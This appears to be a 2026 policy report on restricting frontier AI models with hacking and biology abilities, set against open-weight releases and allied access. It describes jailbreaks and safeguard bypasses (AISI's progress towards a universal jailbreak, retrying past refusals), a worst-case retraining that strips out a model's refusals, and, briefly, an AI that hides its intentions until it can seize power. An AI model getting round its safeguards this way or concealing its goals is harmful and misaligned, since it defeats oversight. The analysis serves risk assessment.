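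With such safeguards, Anthropic would have received the government's reasons in writing during the June episode, and could have asked a judge to examine its comparison with weaker models. A secret hearing could protect details that might help attackers. The Remote Access Security Act, by contrast, would fix the weakness in the Commerce Department's legal position. If passed without these safeguards, it would make a similar directive easier to defend in court, even if the evidence for the directive were no better.

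### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's 2025 code of practice lists cyberattacks and biological weapons among the risks to assess.

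The European threshold is public, unlike the NSA's, so a developer can work out in advance whether a model is likely to cross it. But it measures the number of calculations used in training rather than how dangerous the model is, and as training methods improve, a developer can build a model that is better at hacking with fewer calculations. The classified American tests measure the dangerous ability directly, but almost nobody can check them.

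The act does not require a licence before release or let officials help choose early users. After release, the Commission can impose fines or, in serious cases, restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The law sets out the procedures and penalties, which is much of what Anthropic asked for in June, but a slower process could be a weakness if a dangerous jailbreak were spreading.

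Britain has relied on developers' cooperation. AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but it depends on developers for access and has no power to stop a release. Its advantage is its skilled testers, who can find a weakness and tell the company privately. A regulator without them would have to rely on what the company reported.

Neither approach gave European governments any influence over the June directive. The EU can keep a model off its market, and AISI can warn a developer about a flaw, but neither can make an American company offer a model that the US government has told it to withhold.

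## Can restrictions last when open models keep improving?

A restriction on one company's model works only until someone else offers an equally capable model without limits. In 2026, open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so restricting a new model gave defenders roughly half a year to prepare. The lag in biology is less clear. Developers can make an open-weight model worse at dangerous biology by leaving some material out of its training data, but this is unlikely to work as well for hacking.

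### How far behind open-weight models are

Testers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by giving a new open-weight model the same tasks as older closed models. They find the closed model that did about as well and count the months between the release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025.

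The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with February's Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity and with December's GPT-5.2 overall. CAISI had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier overall. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months in overall ability since January.

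| Tester | Open-weight model | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
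| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |

The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8–10 months on private ones but only 4–6 months on public ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.6 on a software test whose questions had not leaked. Most of the recent figures for the lag in cyber capabilities are still shorter than the eight months that Ee and Kraprayoon estimated from past trends.

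About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a restricted model, anyone could download an open-weight model that did nearly as well on ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Google's Chrome browser. CAISI gave Mythos Preview a score of 57.2%, and Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3* reports 54.4% for the open-weight model of that name. Z.ai's method gave GLM-5.2 three points more than CAISI's did, so the real difference may be nearer six points.

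A lag of a few months means a bigger difference in ability when progress is fast. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the newest model can handle tasks longer than those of a model L months behind by a factor of

2^(L/4.7),

which is 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for seven. If developers restrict each new model in turn, attackers who rely on open-weight models will stay behind defenders who have the newest one. This doesn't help a hospital that never gets the newest model, because the attackers it faces keep improving.

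None of these figures applies to biology. AISI warns against using its result to judge other abilities. CAISI tested how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, and found that it answered more of them than the American models did. CAISI did not test whether the answers were right.

### How abilities spread

A rival can develop the same abilities independently. *GLM-5.3*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its work. Z.ai has been releasing GLM models since 2021. Independent development takes skilled people, money and many advanced chips, and the United States limits chip exports to China to try to slow this development.

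Chip limits may do less to slow improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all its gains to post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text. Given two hours per flaw, GLM-5.3 exploited 105 of the 869 known flaws in ExploitGym, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, any organisation with enough skill and chips could have tried similar improvements.

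A developer can also copy another model's abilities by distillation, which means training on that model's answers. This is cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

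Companies can slow distillation by closing accounts that send suspicious requests, hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, and using classifiers, as Anthropic does for Fable. Safeguards against hacking requests may also help, since a copy can learn only from the answers the original gives. An assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for the gap. But GLM-5.3 did much better on exploit tests a month later, so a developer can probably make up for missing answers with its own training.

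The third route is to steal the weights. A thief would get the newest model immediately, without the classifiers that surround it. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. Copying a model of that size at one megabyte a second would take almost nine days, giving security staff time to notice. Developers can also restrict which employees can reach the weights. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, so a theft might help one attacker greatly without making the model public.

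### The case for open release

Openness can help defenders who can't get the restricted models. Attackers can use stolen accounts, jailbreaks or open-weight models, while a volunteer who maintains a small software project may not qualify for a vetted programme. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give such defenders the same class of abilities that attackers can get, instead of leaving those abilities to a few rich organisations. Hugging Face has an interest in the outcome because it runs the main website for sharing open models, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest. Saxe's *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* warns that tighter safeguards also hold back startups and independent researchers who could invent new defences.

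AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A town council or small charity might be able to afford regular security checks with the cheapest model. Lower prices help attackers too, but many criminals can already pay $85 for a chance to break into a company.

Some organisations can't send their data to an outside company. A bank investigating a break-in, for example, may need to examine files that contain customers' records. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep the files inside its network. The developer also can't change or withdraw a model that someone has downloaded. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June, its customers lost access overnight, while people who had downloaded other models could keep using them.

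Public weights also let outsiders examine a model without asking permission. Researchers can study its internal workings, test ways to make it safer and repeat each other's experiments on the same version. AISI depends on open-weight models for some of its safety research. With a hosted model, the developer decides what outsiders may test and can replace the model during a study.

The political argument against restriction is that it gives a few companies and officials too much power over who may use the best tools. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the existing approach excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run. Open models give customers an alternative if a company raises its prices or a government cuts off their access.

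Events in 2026 give this side some support. In early October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, noting that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month with little public sign of new harm. Lambert became less sure after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it and accepts that "fine" may be the wrong word.

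One weakness in Lambert's comparison is that by the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, users of Mythos Preview had spent months fixing flaws, including hundreds in Firefox. An open release in April would have given attackers the model before that work started. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported were still unpatched in the autumn, so attackers evidently needed more than a capable model to cause a disaster.

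### The case for restriction

A company can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. People downloaded GLM-5.3 about 410,000 times in one month from its main page alone, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. Because a company that withholds a model can still release it later, it has good reason to wait for better evidence when the danger is uncertain, provided that waiting doesn't harm defenders too much.

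People who download an open-weight model often don't need to remove its safeguards to misuse it. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. When someone discovers a new way to misuse a hosted model, its developer can change the safeguards for everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it.

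Even a short delay can prevent harm if defenders use it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. If open-weight models had gained this ability six months later, browser makers would have had six more months to find ways to get fixes to users faster.

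A delay matters most for attackers who could not develop the ability themselves. Lopez Conte's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, focuses on malicious groups outside governments and finds that policy has not kept up with them.

One objection to restrictions is that open-weight models improve whatever any single company does. Lawfare cites Kimi 2.5, which performed competitively on structured security tasks about two months after Opus 4.5 came out, although it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Such progress limits how long a restriction can work, but one that works for only a few months may still be worthwhile.

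Another reply is that society can deal with criminal hacking as it appears. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* contrasts such hacking with an AI system that hides its intentions until it can seize power, in which case waiting for evidence would be foolish. Ordinary hacking usually gives some warning, because victims notice and companies respond. But the first clear sign of a successful biological attack might be an epidemic. Restricting models before anyone has seen serious harm is therefore easier to justify in biology than in computing.

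### Weighing the marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Describe the threat: who might misuse the model, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already work against it.
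4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people can defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

A criminal might use GLM-5.3 to steal files from Firefox users. Expert attackers could already turn published fixes into exploits, but it took time and skill. Firefox's main defence is automatic updates, which leave an attacker little time to use each exploit. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that the model makes the attack cheaper, since a criminal can spend $1,000 instead of hiring an expert. As Lambert points out, the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious web page.

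The added risk seems real but manageable, because the browser's makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. The main uncertainty is whether ordinary criminals could get the same results as Epoch AI's researchers. If a device's manufacturer takes months to issue a patch, the first four steps might have similar results, but defence would be far harder. The same model can therefore add much more risk for one product than for another.

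### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI considered the threat that someone would download the model, remove its safeguards and train it to help novices make a known biological weapon. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to do this itself. The company assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain a model but not build one from scratch.

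The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to browse the web for answers and gave it extra biology material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for it to find.

The retrained model was better at biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored one point higher than the company's closed o3 model on tacit knowledge and lower on the others. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

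Wallace and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss by comparing it with open-weight models that people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of these models scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. They concluded that the release might add a little biological ability without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the retrained model below the High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity.

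The other steps gave mixed results. DNA screening and the difficulty of laboratory work already provided some protection, but if the estimate proved wrong, governments would need months or years to improve vaccines and surveillance. It was therefore sensible to ask for stronger evidence than in the Firefox case, and the worst-case tests provided some.

The same approach barely improved the model at hacking. After Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 security challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, it completed none of the simulated network attacks. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as managing time and using tools. Z.ai's gains with GLM-5.3 a year later show that further training can achieve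 more.

The tests probably missed some of what a determined attacker could achieve. The training sets were fairly small, and Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss on the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared their retrained model with rivals they had not retrained, which may have understated what an attacker could do with the rivals and so overstated the risk that gpt-oss added.

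Their paper also identifies a problem with relying only on marginal risk. Each developer can point out that its model is only slightly better than the previous one, while the total danger keeps growing. If each of ten releases raises a risk by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk too.

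By 2026, absolute risk had become more important. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matches the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. An open-weight model could therefore already have reached the High level, although CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 did not measure its ability in biology. Running a test like OpenAI's on the newest Chinese models would help settle the question.

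### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a list of keywords to find documents related to biological threats. Their strictest version removed every document containing at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the main training set. Another version used a second AI system to put some harmless documents back in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

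The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version of a test of related biological knowledge, and they did not do noticeably worse on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

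This is a large improvement, but an attacker could overcome it. The longest retraining took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so continuing for longer would be cheap. Finding good training material may be harder. The research dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material could be even harder to assemble.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract with a question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a second safeguard prevented this, but none of their defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The study used small models and multiple-choice questions about safer, related knowledge, so it can't show how much filtering would hinder a real weapons project.

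OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. It cut several biological datasets by about half, yet the model did as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Halving a dataset may leave enough examples for a model to learn the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more of the relevant text.

Later work has tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens because filtering whole documents can discard a lot of useful text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that made the model worse at predicting unwanted text. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text to restore a one-billion-parameter model's medical knowledge as with filtering alone. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but a developer would want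 to keep most medical knowledge in a real model.

Some biological design tools already rely on filtering their training data. Evo 2's data leaves out viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how well this protection survives retraining in such tools, and aims to measure how much computing it takes to restore the missing abilities.

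Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. A model needs particular facts to advise someone on a virus, and a developer can remove many of the documents that contain them. Removing texts about exploits would probably do less, because hacking skill comes largely from general programming ability, as it did in Mythos Preview, and the developer wants to keep that ability.

### Delays and partial access

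Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for considering options between open and closed models. A developer can release the weights later, leave some knowledge out of the model, or give the weights only to certain people.

| Approach | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | Defenders get time to prepare | Attackers eventually get the whole model |
| Filter the training data | Some protection remains after the release | Attackers can supply the missing information |
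| Give weights to vetted researchers | Outsiders can study the model closely | One leak can make the weights public |
| Host the model for vetted users | The developer can still withdraw access | Users depend on the developer |

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Two weeks is enough time to find an obvious problem and perhaps fix a few flaws, but not to get patches onto most of the world's computers. A company could instead host a model for six months before publishing its weights. Defenders would have much longer to prepare, and the public would still get the model eventually.

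Giving weights to selected researchers preserves more of the benefits of openness than hosted access, but a single leak can make the weights public. Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Vetting works better for hosted models because a developer can close a leaked account.

Filtering could make hosted access safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only for vetted biologists. A jailbreak would then reveal less, because the model itself would not contain that knowledge. This approach relies on a filtered model's ability to use information it is given, which is also what makes filtering unreliable in an open-weight model.

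Combining filtering with a long delay before release would be reasonable for an open-weight model with worrying biological abilities. The delay would give others time to test whether they could restore the filtered knowledge before the release became irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists tamper resistance as an unsolved problem, so a developer should not assume that filtering has worked.

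For hacking, delaying a model's release mainly gives people more time to fix vulnerabilities, and how much time they get depends on what other developers do. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than three weeks later. If just one company had waited six months, attackers could have downloaded the other's model.

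## Which allies have been given defensive tools, and on what terms?

Allied defenders mostly get access to American models that American companies still control. By November 2026, OpenAI had given access to NATO's core institutions, the EU's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. Anthropic has invited organisations from more than 15 countries into Project Glasswing, but it is much harder to confirm who outside the United States can use its newest Mythos models. The clearest published results come from the EU.

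### Why defend another country's networks?

Countries run the same software, so a weakness in one country can harm others. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malicious code called NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. The code spread abroad through companies' internal networks and stopped work at the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. Better security at the small Ukrainian firm that made M.E.Doc could have protected both companies.

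Countries also share infrastructure. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that Ukrainian forces used. The same attack cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

Military allies also hold each other's secrets. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Chinese military hackers had broken into Japan's classified defence networks. The NSA discovered the intrusion in 2020, and its director flew to Tokyo to warn the government. When an ally's network is insecure, the United States must either risk its own secrets or share less.

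Attackers can look for whichever partner is weakest. Suppose each of NATO's 32 members has a 2% chance each year of letting an intruder into a shared system. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%.

The chance would fall only to 47% if one member made its defences perfect, but to 28% if every member halved its risk. The calculation assumes that break-ins are independent and that any one of them reaches the shared system, which good separation between networks can prevent. But it explains why a country with strong defences may gain more from helping its partners than from further improving its own.

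### What can one country share with another?

| Form of help | What the recipient gains | What the provider keeps control of |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | It can search its own systems for flaws | The weights, the safeguards and the power to end access |
| Access for testing only | It learns what attackers may soon be able to do | Which version the recipient tests, and for how long |
| Flaws and patches that others found | It gets protection without needing the model | Which software to scan, and when to disclose the flaws |
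| Threat warnings | It has time to prepare | The method and evidence behind the warning |
| Training and technical help | Its staff keep the skills after access ends | The tools, and the choice of whom to train |

Hosted access lets a company share a model widely without releasing its weights. The five pillars of OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan include both "democratizing cyber defense" and "preserving visibility and control in deployment".

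Patches are the easiest defence to share, but nobody can restrict them to allies. A fix for a widely used open-source program also protects its users in Russia and China. In August, Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source projects, automate scanning and patching, or try to make a project resistant to whole classes of attack.

An ally can benefit from a model it can't use. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that vetted American public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, an Amazon cloud service that US citizens operate. Approved customers can use it there on work that falls under American arms export rules. If a contractor used it to find a flaw in the software of an aircraft that several allies fly, the allies could get the fix in an update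 without seeing the model or the exploit.

Warnings are easy to send, but the recipient may be unable to check them. Anthropic promised in June to give the US government its threat reports before publishing them, so American officials may see warnings before anyone else. They can then decide which allies to tell early.

### Britain's early tests

Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview in the spring, while the public had no access to it. This gave the British government its own evidence that the model could take over a small, weakly defended company network, so AISI did not have to rely on Anthropic's account for its security advice.

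Anthropic also benefits from these tests. AISI's testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which gave the company a chance to strengthen its safeguards.

But a tester learns only about the version it receives. AISI's first results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. A government that relied only on those results could have underestimated what the partners could do.

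Testing a model also does not fix anything by itself. A hospital becomes safer only when someone uses the model, or advice from the tests, to fix the hospital's systems.

### Project Glasswing's foreign members

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing. They are based in more than 15 countries, and most provide critical infrastructure to many others (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The expansion brought in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

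Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Quartz (2026), although the American data company Rubrik identified itself as one. Reuters reported that they included government organisations. It is unclear how much of the access went abroad. Since the group includes Rubrik and represents more than 15 countries, at least 15 members must be foreign, but nearly 150 could be.

The number of members in a country is also a poor measure of how well the programme protects it. Many of the new members are vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits that maintain code other organisations depend on. A hospital in a country with no members still benefits if the maker of its equipment finds a flaw and sends out a patch.

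Foreign partners waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5 after the June shut-off. When the government allowed Anthropic to restore access on 26 June, more than 100 American companies and institutions regained the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to its international partners.

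Some organisations in the limited-access programme together reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic did not break this figure down by country, so it is unclear how much foreign members gained. The figure counts flaws found, some of which may still be unfixed.

The most detailed example is American. One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, spanning 138 code repositories, in 12 days. The firm said this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, because checking and fixing flaws remained harder than finding them.

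### The EU's cybersecurity agency

The EU had to negotiate for access to Mythos 5. On 10 September, an EU spokesman confirmed that Anthropic had granted access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was testing the model. The New Indian Express reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 came three months after the model's launch, and five months after the first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview. Any such delay shortens an ally's head start. The first defenders' head start over attackers is A − D, so an ally that gets the same ability d months after them has a head start of only

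A − D − d.

By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing. If ENISA had depended on Anthropic alone, it would have had no head start on that level of ability, but it could use OpenAI's models in the meantime. The access was still worth having because Mythos 5 is stronger than Mythos Preview.

According to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026), ENISA has reported using those models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are now public.

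In a larger review published in November, ENISA and CERT-EU, which helps protect EU institutions from cyberattacks, used models from OpenAI and other developers to look for flaws in the code of 27 projects. Fox and Lion report that the projects' maintainers judged 95% of 88 potential issues, or about 84, to be real. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) describes the 95% as a share of the issues that maintainers assessed, so fewer than 84 would be confirmed if they did not assess all 88.

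This is good evidence that the models' reports were accurate, because the maintainers who judged them had no reason to favour the models. The rate is also close to the 94.2% that Anthropic reports for its own open-source findings. The review is weaker evidence that EU institutions are safer. It covered source code and not running applications, so attackers may be unable to reach some of the flaws in practice, and confirmed flaws still need to be patched.

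### NATO

OpenAI was considering a deal with NATO by March 2026. Techzine reported that the talks at first seemed to cover all the alliance's computer systems, but an OpenAI spokesperson said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had misspoken and that only unclassified networks were under discussion.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it was working with the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs much of the alliance's technology. Through NCIA, NATO's core institutions can use OpenAI's advanced cybersecurity models. This access is part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which covers authorised work such as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes.

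NATO's core institutions are separate from its members' governments, so this arrangement does not automatically protect a Portuguese or Norwegian ministry. Members need their own access, which OpenAI has given to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

OpenAI reported that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting text the models read as well as text they wrote. That is less work than it sounds, because AI agents reread much of their earlier work at each step. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens at each of 200 steps uses 20 million on a single task. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would be enough for 15,000 tasks a month.

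The figure measures how much NATO used the models, not how many flaws it found or fixed. "Up to" suggests that usage was probably lower in some months, and EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not specify the period. NATO still seems to be working out what it gets for the money. NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, expects to learn more about "the underlying economics of AI models" as the agency expands its use of them.

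NATO has also used the models for training. Its cyber defence centre in Estonia organised Crossed Swords, an exercise held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, with an emphasis on human oversight. Participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations. OpenAI helped them, according to Tucker (2026) in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*.

Crossed Swords has traditionally trained people to play attackers. This is a legitimate defensive use, because defenders need realistic opponents to practise against. But participants will keep what they learned about building agents that attack networks, and their governments could use that knowledge for real operations.

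### Ukraine, Japan and other partners

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure, although Ukraine is not a member of NATO. Ukraine faces more determined attackers than most NATO members, so its defenders may see new kinds of attack first. Their warnings could help the countries that supply the tools.

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. OpenAI sets the price of its own models, so the value of the subsidised access depends partly on what the company would otherwise charge.

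*Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that Japanese banks are working with Google and Anthropic to use frontier models for cyberdefence. Such a partnership need not include Mythos, because Anthropic's less restricted models can also find flaws. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, had already asked the United States in June to explain the shut-off of access, according to ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026).

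Australia, Canada and New Zealand exchange threat information with Britain and the United States through the Five Eyes partnership, which published its joint warning about AI and cyberattacks in June. This sharing is between governments and doesn't by itself give a country access to a private company's model.

Some countries may be able to buy only the safeguarded version of a model. The technology site tbreak reported in September that customers in the United Arab Emirates could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations.

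### Who outside the United States can use Mythos?

The answer changed several times in 2026.

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | Glasswing invites new members from more than 15 countries |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 American organisations |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | A set of American organisations |
| 10 September | Mythos 5 | ENISA, for testing |
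| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Applicants who qualify for one of three access tiers |
| 30 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted American public-sector teams, through GovCloud |

ENISA is the clearest case of a foreign public body with access to Mythos 5. When the EU announced that access, some American organisations already had the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only in the United States, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that it was working with the US government to include more international partners.

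Foreign access probably widened in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that all three tiers would include Mythos 5.1 and later models, and Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into the top tier. If that includes the foreign organisations that joined in June, defenders in more than 15 countries may now have a recent Mythos model. But the US government helps review applications for the top tier, and Anthropic did not name the foreign members when they joined, so outsiders can't easily check whether they have access.

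GPT-6 Astra is in the same class as Mythos. It did better than Mythos 5 in Irregular's simulated attacks, and ENISA had access to it by September. For many allies, getting Mythos may therefore matter less than having a good arrangement with at least one of the two companies.

### A warning without the method

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, is the clearest case of sharing a warning while withholding the details. The companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods in the statement.

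Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist attack even by quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to these standards. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026), the US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat.

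A mathematical weakness like this is harder to repair than a programming mistake, which affects one program and which that program's maintainer can correct. The weakness affects every program that uses the method, even if the programmers made no mistakes. Owners have to replace the method, and both ends of a connection must support the new one. An American government department that switches still can't use the new method with an ally that hasn't, so the United States has a practical reason to warn its allies.

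The warning was useful without the details because it pointed to a safe replacement, which a bank can start switching to without knowing how the weakness works. But a bank that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't tell which systems to switch first. One clue is that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report described in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026).

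An early warning is worth most to governments with secrets that must last. An eavesdropper can record scrambled messages today and read them once a method of breaking them becomes available. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for this danger, with quantum computers in mind. If messages must stay secret for x years, switching takes y years, and attackers will be able to break the old method in z years, some secrets will come out too early if

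x + y > z.

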